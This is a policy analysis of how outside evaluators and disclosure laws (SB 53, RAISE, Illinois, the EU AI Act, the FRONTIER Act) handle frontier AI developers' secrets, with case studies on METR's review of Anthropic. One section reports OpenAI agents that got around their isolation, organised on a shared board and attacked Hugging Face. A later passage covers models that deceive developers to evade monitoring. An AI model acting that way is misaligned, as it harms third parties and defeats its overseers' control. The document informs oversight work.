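Readers can start by checking how much of the evidence for each of METR's claims is public. The best-supported claim is about the speed of improvement. METR published an analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. On this evidence, a sceptic could accept that progress has accelerated but doubt that its pace has doubled.

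The claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is weaker, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR also says it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but readers are even less able to check this because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

When the evidence for a claim is hidden, an evaluator's report can still inform readers, but how much depends on the evaluator, so readers have to judge her. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. A careful evaluator would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Her report should raise the reader's confidence to about 82%. If she published her evidence and critics could expose three-quarters of her false claims, confidence in a claim they hadn't exposed could rise to about 95%. A friendly evaluator who would make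 the claim just as often if it were true, but 70% of the time if it were false, should raise the reader's confidence only to 56%.

There are some reasons to trust METR here. Mowshowitz says its team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming what it already believed. METR was also willing to contradict Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

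METR could say this partly because it had read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may have been literally true, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

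Rapid progress isn't clearly bad news for a company that hopes to sell shares, so the main conclusion shouldn't count as an admission against Anthropic's interest. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even the researchers who saw it, at both organisations, were significantly uncertain about it. Brinsa describes the twofold estimate as the judgement of most, not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

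Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for evaluators to issue verdicts and expect people to accept them. That uncertainty is a good argument for publishing more of the evidence. Cotra, who works for METR but wrote in a personal capacity, says outside scientists should have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but not that the evaluator is right about a hard scientific question. Publishing the evidence also lets people find out which evaluators are good.

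Cotra points out that AI companies find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information with each other in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents. A redaction that keeps a training method from a rival may therefore also keep a useful safety method from it. Developers could be asked to apply a much stronger presumption in favour of publishing to safety methods than to training methods, although one experiment may reveal both.

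### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had a similarly broad right to cut material when outsiders investigated how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the public learned far more. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Goyal and colleagues report that the two sides had agreed on seven questions beforehand, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

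InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to Mowshowitz's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Each agent set aside its own task to help the others, and they worked out their own hierarchy and procedures.

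OpenAI published its own technical report, but Mowshowitz thought it mostly confirmed what people already knew. The outside investigators therefore added a great deal, even though the company controlled the redactions. Cotra later wrote that anyone who read their report carefully could interpret the incident about as well as the investigators could. They included an appendix on their methods but didn't publish their prompts or code.

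This case probably differs from the Anthropic assessment mostly because of its subject. Messages between agents are excellent evidence of what went wrong, but a rival can learn little from them about how to train a better model. The attack was also already public, so OpenAI had less to gain from hiding it. A right to cut any non-public information did limited damage in this case, but it removed most of the key evidence when the question was how a company makes progress.

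The list of seven questions may have restricted the public's knowledge more than any redaction did. If OpenAI refused to include a question, readers couldn't tell from the report that it was missing, as they could with redacted text. Mowshowitz had hoped to learn about OpenAI's decision-making and safety culture, but the investigation focused on the agents. Evaluators could partly solve this by publishing both the questions they proposed and those the company accepted. They would also need the right to follow up on surprises, since nobody could have known in advance to ask about a hierarchy that the agents had invented.

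### When employees talk without permission

Evaluators may also receive confidential information from employees who have no permission to share it. For example, a developer might dismiss a researcher after finding out that he gave such information to an outside evaluator.

A developer has a reasonable case for acting against an employee who informally shares confidential information with an evaluator. It can't keep secrets if each employee decides which ones to share, and the evaluator may never have agreed to protect the information. The developer also has to consider how it would treat an employee who gave the same information to a rival.

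The researcher could reply that the company controls the official route. Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The terms protect OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, but they do little to reassure an employee who believes the managers are the problem.

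Outsiders might never find out whether the dismissed employee was trying to report a danger or was just careless, though the difference would matter a great deal in judging his dismissal. In either case, other employees would learn that an unofficial conversation can get them fired. Evaluators can't rely much on such conversations, because if they publish what they hear, they may expose the person who told them and lose their own access.

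A safer arrangement would let any employee speak in confidence to an embedded evaluator about safety. She couldn't publish the conversation, but she could use it to decide which documents to request officially. The developer would still have a say over what information was released, but wouldn't know who had told her where to look. Evaluators can also ask the developer whether anyone has raised a concern, although the answer then comes from the company itself. During its 2025 review, METR sensibly asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it.

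### Six ways to control publication

The designs below can be combined, and most existing agreements use more than one.

| Design | What it protects | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Company approval | All the developer's secrets, including those an evaluator might not recognise | The developer delays or blocks an embarrassing report |
| Redaction on listed grounds, with an expiry date | Secrets, for as long as they are valuable | The developer stretches a ground to cover an awkward fact, or keeps extending the date |
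| Notice of each cut | Readers, who can see where evidence is missing | The developer keeps evidence out of the draft, or the evaluator hints that a harmless cut hides something terrible |
| A neutral arbiter | Each side from unreasonable demands by the other | The developer chooses a sympathetic arbiter or drags out the dispute |
| An unredacted copy for a regulator or board | Secrets from rivals, while someone with authority sees the evidence | The recipient ignores the report or uses it for its own purposes |
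| Conclusions in fixed wording | The main finding from haggling over adjectives | The developer helps to write categories that make a serious result sound mild |

Requiring the developer's approval before publication is hard to justify when a deadline for comments would serve most of the same purposes. The developer could have, say, ten working days to correct errors and identify secrets. After that, the evaluator would publish, even if the developer hadn't replied.

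Listed grounds for cutting text are useful only if someone checks that the developer applies them honestly. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The report had five cuts, each explained in a footnote. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR still thought that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The mislabelling did little harm here, but it shows how easily a developer can apply a ground too broadly.

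An **expiry date** on confidentiality would help because secrets in this industry lose their value quickly. If a training method loses half its value to rivals every four months, only an eighth is left after a year. The evidence also becomes less useful to the public, since a warning about next month's model is of little use next year. But readers could still use old evidence to check whether the evaluator had drawn the right conclusion, and so decide how far to trust her next report. METR's assessment of Anthropic seems a good candidate for delayed publication.

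**Notice of each cut** worked well in the 2025 review, in which METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. It works less well when the developer writes the document and can leave things out. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on Anthropic's February report, METR found no marked redactions to comment on. Yet the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to exclude it. If readers penalize developers more for marked redactions than for omissions they can't see, developers will learn to leave evidence out without marking it. A better notice would list the evidence behind each major conclusion and say whether it is public.

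No agreement announced so far provides for a neutral arbiter in these disputes, but METR has done something similar in an advisory role. In 2025 it judged Anthropic's redactions by their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between commercial and public interests, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. An arbiter could apply the same four tests and make binding decisions. The evaluator couldn't fill this role because she can't be neutral about cuts to her own report. The arbiter would also need enough technical knowledge to suggest less precise wording when neither publication nor deletion seemed right. Appointing her would mean that one more person knew the confidential information.

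**An unredacted copy** is the most direct answer to the problem in the Anthropic case. Mowshowitz accepts the cuts as necessary to get the report at all, but thinks Congress should see the full version and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. But a government recipient has its own interests. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Governments can also be secretive. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A company's board can act faster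 than a government and is less likely to leak, but its members may be reluctant to delay a profitable model. Sending copies to both would make it harder for either to suppress a finding, but would increase the risk of leaks.

Fixed wording suits facts that readers will want to compare between reports. In its report on four developers, METR used a standard statement that, except where noted, the developers had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers can look for the same statement in the next report and ask about any change. Fixed wording is riskier for results near a threshold, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" shows. Fixed wording for such results should require a best estimate and a range, so that 1.97 can't be reported only as "below two". If even the estimate is too sensitive to publish, the evaluator should be free to say the result is close to the threshold.

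## What the law requires developers to disclose, and to whom

The terms that METR and Apollo negotiated bind only the companies that agreed to them, but since 2025 several governments have required developers of advanced models to disclose some information. Under these laws, some information goes to the public, some to a regulator in confidence and some to an auditor. The rest stays inside the company, and it can include important evidence. For example, when a developer cuts a trade secret from a report that California requires, it must keep the full text for five years, but nobody else automatically gets a copy.

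### California's SB 53

California enacted the first of the US laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The governor had vetoed a broader bill the year before, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described the new one as "very light-touch". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers companies that train a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

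A large developer has to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it uses outside evaluators. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses.

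SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, though the law doesn't set a safety standard or require an outside test. This could make some voluntary promises enforceable. If OpenAI wrote Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" into its framework, for example, California could fine the company for not keeping it. But a developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the threat of a fine gives developers a reason to promise less.

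The confidential filings go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These filings are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't use it to obtain them. From January 2027, the Office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals.

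A developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to other people. If only its own staff use the model, the state gets a summary of any risk assessment and the public gets nothing about that model. This gap is large because developers use some models for a long time before releasing them.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or over the problem. These provisions don't cover reports to outside evaluators, so the researcher in the last section who lost his job for talking to one couldn't rely on them. He might have been protected if he had taken the same information to the attorney general.

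### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of SB 53 word for word, including the grounds for redaction. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

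The differences mostly strengthen the regulator. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. They must file their internal-use summaries every three months unless the regulator agrees to a different schedule. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the filings, and it can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers will pay for the office in proportionate shares. They must also register with it and, if privately held, name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company.

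In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law includes rules on the auditor's access and on the retention and publication of the results, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Daily Herald reports that concerns from Anthropic and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications and on protecting proprietary information. Lawmakers also made clear that private citizens can't sue under the law.

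According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers' registration and whistleblower duties start in January 2027, and their framework and audit duties start in January 2028. A model released today could therefore be obsolete before any Illinois auditor examines the company that made it.

Other states are preparing for audits without requiring them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws from 2026. One calls for a state agency to develop standards for auditors, and the other bars anyone not on a new register from conducting AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

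### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers more developers than the American laws, because its duties for general-purpose models don't depend on revenue. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes a model has this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The Act also requires developers to disclose information to a wider range of recipients. The public gets a summary of the training data, which identifies the main sources but not each individual work. This partly answers the question of the illustrator who wanted to know whose pictures a developer had used. She wouldn't learn even that much under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Companies that build products on a model get information about its abilities and limits. The European Commission's AI Office can ask for fuller technical documents, which it must keep confidential. Developers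 of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the Office.

A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. They have to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused and has to show compliance with the Act in some other way.

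Only the Californian and European rules were fully in operation in December 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Over $500 million in revenue | Those with systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| What the public gets | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same, plus a list of registered developers | Framework, model reports and published audit results | Training-data summary and some safety summaries |
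| What the regulator gets | Incidents within 15 days, internal-use summaries | Incidents within 72 hours, internal-use summaries | Incident reports and registration details | Technical documents, framework, model reports, serious incidents |
| What an auditor gets | No audit required | No audit required | Access for a yearly compliance audit | Access for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Grounds for withholding | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Proprietary information has special protection in audits | Commercial sensitivity, or harm to safeguards |
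| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts in January 2027 | Starts in January 2027, with framework and audits in 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

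A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million under European law, but at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a national version, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; US House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The bill would require two kinds of outside review.

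Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. A developer would count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years and earned more than $50 million. Very large developers, which had spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion, would also need a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and cover models the company uses only internally.

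The verifier matters more because a company can pass a compliance audit by following a weak framework. But judging precautions is difficult. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is partly a question of values. There are technical difficulties too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

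The bill handles access and publication better than the contracts in the last section do. The verifier could see unredacted records and speak to staff, and would have to describe any important limit on that access. It would send its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the official copy first. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted version within 30 days. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and that defying one could cost up to $10 million a day.

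The federal fine for an ordinary violation would be up to $1 million for each day it continued. Suppose that honestly reporting a problem would delay a model by a week, and that the model would earn $10 million a day. Reporting would cost the developer $70 million, so a single $1 million fine wouldn't deter it from hiding the problem, even if it were sure to get caught. If it hid the problem for 100 days, the fine could reach $100 million. A fine that large would deter a developer that thought its chance of getting caught was above 70%.

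The developer would still choose and pay its own auditor and verifier, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat's pollution audits, but payment for the yearly audit couldn't depend on the result. The bill would protect a licensed verifier from almost any lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the verifier committed wilful misconduct. Few organisations might take the work without some protection, but under the bill a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence.

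CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the bill's audit proposal in September 2026, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) links this change of position to the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents that summer. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

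### Voluntary arrangements with the White House

For now, the federal government relies mostly on requests and promises. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework*, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give 30 days' notice of powerful new models. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each company's contracts determine the evaluator, the depth of access and the right to publish.

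The administration planned to show its voluntary testing framework only to participating companies. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organisations from both left and right asked the White House to publish it.

The administration could reasonably keep parts of such a framework secret, such as the test questions and any methods that might help attackers. But it could still disclose which dangers the tests cover, who receives the results, and what happens when a model fails. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a statement that a developer took part means anything, or when the rules change.

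### Incidents that nobody has to report

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways, three of which require serious harm to have already happened. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury, and a catastrophe counts only once the harm has occurred. The fourth definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

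The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably met none of these definitions. No deaths or injuries are known, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The fourth definition is arguable, because the agents communicated despite OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. But OpenAI could reply that the agents found a gap without deceiving anyone, or that the attack didn't materially raise the risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets a definition, and because the filings are confidential, the public can't check whether it filed a report.

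SB 53's definition of weight theft is even harder to defend. If a criminal group stole a leading model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft until it led to someone's death or injury, when the warning would be much less useful. New York uses the same definitions, so its shorter reporting deadline doesn't solve the problem.

The FRONTIER Act would make developers report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. This requirement would probably cover the Hugging Face attack. The EU code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, though the EU AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market, and the agents involved in the attack were still in development.

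Broader definitions would bring in more reports of trivial incidents. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer might wonder whether it includes an agent that deletes the wrong file. A regulator could publish examples and let developers report minor cases in batches. Some near misses might also reach regulators through the voluntary schemes discussed in the next section.

### Trade secrets that the company defines

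Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the developer decides what counts as a trade secret. It must describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as it can without revealing what it wants to protect. Neither law requires anyone to compare the published report with the original. Hattingh's warning that developers could use trade secrets to avoid accountability therefore seems well founded. Even a developer acting in good faith can get this wrong, as Anthropic did when it mislabelled a redaction as intellectual property.

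Developers can also leave out information without redacting it. The law requires a summary of the risk assessments for each new model, and developers have to explain why they redact parts of that summary but not why they leave things out of it. Omissions are also possible in the confidential filings, because California's regulator receives only a summary of each internal-use assessment and SB 53 gives it no explicit power to demand the assessment itself.

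SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But readers who don't know which tests the developer ran can't assume the worst about a missing result the way buyers do in Grossman's model.

The FRONTIER Act would help by sending the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any redacted publication. If an official thought a redaction in a verifier's report was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to examine the original and decide. This is close to the neutral arbiter that private contracts lack, as discussed in the last section. But only the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could request a review, so a journalist or researcher would have to persuade one of them first. The bill also needs clarifying, because one provision gives officials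 only a redacted yearly compliance audit, while another seems to entitle the Under Secretary to the full text.

### The regulators who receive the secrets

A confidential report is useful only if the recipient can understand it and act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services has long experience with wildfires and earthquakes but little with machine learning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It leaves the state to decide, among other things, how officials should sort the reports they receive.

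Regulators have difficulty hiring because they compete with developers for the same people. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic. New York's charge on large developers should help pay for staff, but SB 53 has no such charge. The FRONTIER Act's fees would cover the cost of registering developers, but apparently not the much harder work of reading their reports.

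Federal expertise is concentrated in the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the part of the Commerce Department that assesses new models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes the center as "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The public therefore now sees less of what the government learns.

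The White House has also been taking more control of the centre, beyond the informal reporting mentioned in the last section. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

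Closer supervision could help agencies coordinate when a dangerous cyber capability concerns several of them. A White House official told The Information about problems with coordination. But the White House also wants American companies to succeed and may have political reasons to favour some of them. Officials who know an unreleased model's abilities and test results could delay a critic's product, warn a friendly company about a rival, or keep an embarrassing failure quiet. There is no public evidence that anyone has done these things. Still, the risk gives a company that doesn't trust the officials a reason to share as little as the law allows.

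The FRONTIER Act would increase this risk by sending far more secrets to the same department. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and could issue or lift an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. Verifiers' reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. But the bill would provide some checks by letting state attorneys general receive the verifiers' reports and giving Congress a copy of every emergency order. Publishing a list of who had opened each confidential file, by job title and with a delay if necessary, would be another useful check, and could be done without revealing any of the developer's secrets.

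### Objections to mandatory disclosure

In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that small companies can't afford to comply with disclosure laws. A large company can give such a law to its lawyers, while a start-up may have no lawyers and has to take people away from building its product. Strict rules could then leave the market to the biggest companies. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and so has an interest in the argument, but compliance costs are usually a bigger burden for small companies.

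The current laws mostly avoid this problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that neither law applies to small developers. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model normally has no duties under them. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must publish a short fact sheet. Perault also proposes a fact sheet, and both include the release date and the languages the model supports. SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers.

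SB 53's revenue threshold may be too high. A young company could raise $5 billion and train one of the world's most capable models, yet be exempt from most of the law because it had almost no sales. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover that company once its revenue over three years passed $50 million.

**Forced disclosure may be unconstitutional.** Perault cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against a California law under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. One law made companies assess the risk that children would see harmful material online, and the other made social media companies report on their content policies. The court was more willing to let the state require companies to disclose plain facts than to express opinions on disputed subjects. It also held that the First Amendment limits what the government can make companies tell it in private,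 so keeping a report confidential doesn't remove the problem.

This objection is harder to answer than the one about cost. A law that requires a list of tests and their results is probably fairly safe because the list looks like fact, but a prediction that a model might contribute to 50 deaths is closer to opinion. California could argue that a large developer describes its own framework and summarises the assessments it carried out under it, but the state also decides which subjects the framework must cover. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by asking for more test results and fewer forecasts, which would also make the reports easier to check.

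Disclosure helps attackers and rivals. California's legislature exempted incident reports from the public records law on the grounds that releasing them could threaten public safety. Confidential filing is a reasonable answer, as Ding's model suggests, but it creates new targets for theft. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York, Illinois and perhaps the EU, and each office will need to protect its copy. A regulator could instead leave the most sensitive details on the developer's premises and send inspectors to read them there, as the FRONTIER Act would allow auditors to do.

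SB 53 and the RAISE Act are closer to Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the state laws as substantially harmonised than to Levi and colleagues' description of an "emerging patchwork". A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines, and one well-written framework should satisfy both states. Each state can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine says that together the state laws set a national standard in practice. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, so few large developers could avoid them. OpenAI encouraged key states to pass matching laws, according to Semafor.

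The patchwork of state laws could still get worse if more states pass their own, each with a separate audit. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, Democratic Rep. Scott Peters praises the bill's uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The bill would block states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and would target the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the summary from Trahan's office. Developers would have one set of rules, with stronger audits and larger fines than any state has now. But state regulators would lose the power to demand more, and if the Commerce Department ignored a warning, the public would depend on a state attorney general who had asked to see the reports.

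## Whether disclosure changes what developers do

Even if a state attorney general asks for a verifier's report and finds that it describes a serious danger, the developer may still release the model. Information has an effect only if somebody uses it, and for decades governments have required disclosures about food, finance and pollution that nobody used.

### From disclosure to action

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined 18 disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant to help. According to an earlier policy brief, *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005), when a policy works, people learn something new and change what they buy or how they vote. Companies notice and improve their products to compete. This happens only if the information becomes part of decisions that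 both sides routinely make.

For disclosure to change what an AI developer does, someone outside the developer has to receive a finding, understand it and be able to act on it. The developer then has to feel the effect and change course. If each of these five steps had an independent 80% chance of happening, all five would happen only about a third of the time.

The best-known success of disclosure is in Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C since 1998. Customers see the grade at the door, understand it at once, and can eat somewhere else. Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), hospital admissions for food-related illness fell 13% in Los Angeles in a year and rose 3.2% in the rest of California. Leslie estimated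 that the county had 20% fewer such admissions than it would have had without the grades.

That estimate hasn't held up well. *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* repeated the comparison with more than five times as much hospital data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. They also fell in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. The Transparency Policy Project also reports grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York. The grades probably changed how restaurants behaved, but it is doubtful that they kept many people out of hospital.

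A clearer failure is the international system for reporting infectious diseases. The first cases of SARS appeared in China in November 2002, but China didn't report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until the following February. *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) says that late and inadequate reporting contributed to more than 700 deaths. The first step failed here because other countries didn't have the information they needed to act. US rules on workplace chemicals failed at the second step. Employers supplied plenty of data, but it was too technical for most of the workers it was meant to protect.

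### Where AI disclosure breaks down

Verasight's poll suggested that many people don't know enough to judge AI findings for themselves. Journalists and campaign groups can explain a finding to them, as financial analysts do with company accounts, but only if the developer has published enough about it.

People who understand a published finding may still use it for purposes its publishers didn't intend. Governments introduced nutritional labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers used them to count calories and paid little attention to saturated fat. Similarly, a report that a model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws warns the public but also attracts some customers. Developers' choices about what to publish fit this pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that 12 of 13 companies published tests of what their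 models could do, while only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time.

The hardest step is acting on the information. A customer who dislikes a chatbot's privacy record can switch to another, but boycotting a model doesn't protect a hospital patient when a criminal uses it to attack the hospital's computers. Fung and colleagues say disclosure is suitable only where it is acceptable for some people to end up safer than others. US legislators banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it and letting drivers choose, because they wouldn't accept that children in some places would breathe more lead. Catastrophic risks from AI are more like the risk from leaded petrol than the risk from a dirty restaurant, which customers can avoid by eating elsewhere.

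### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that others can build products on. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. In 2025, two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, and the companies could then respond.

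| Edition | Companies scored | Source of information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, public documents for six | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

The drop in the average score in 2025 is hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and those four averaged about 22. Without them, the overall average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

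Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Companies were also less willing to take part. Of the 23 companies asked for reports, seven provided them, and one of the others said its team was too busy.

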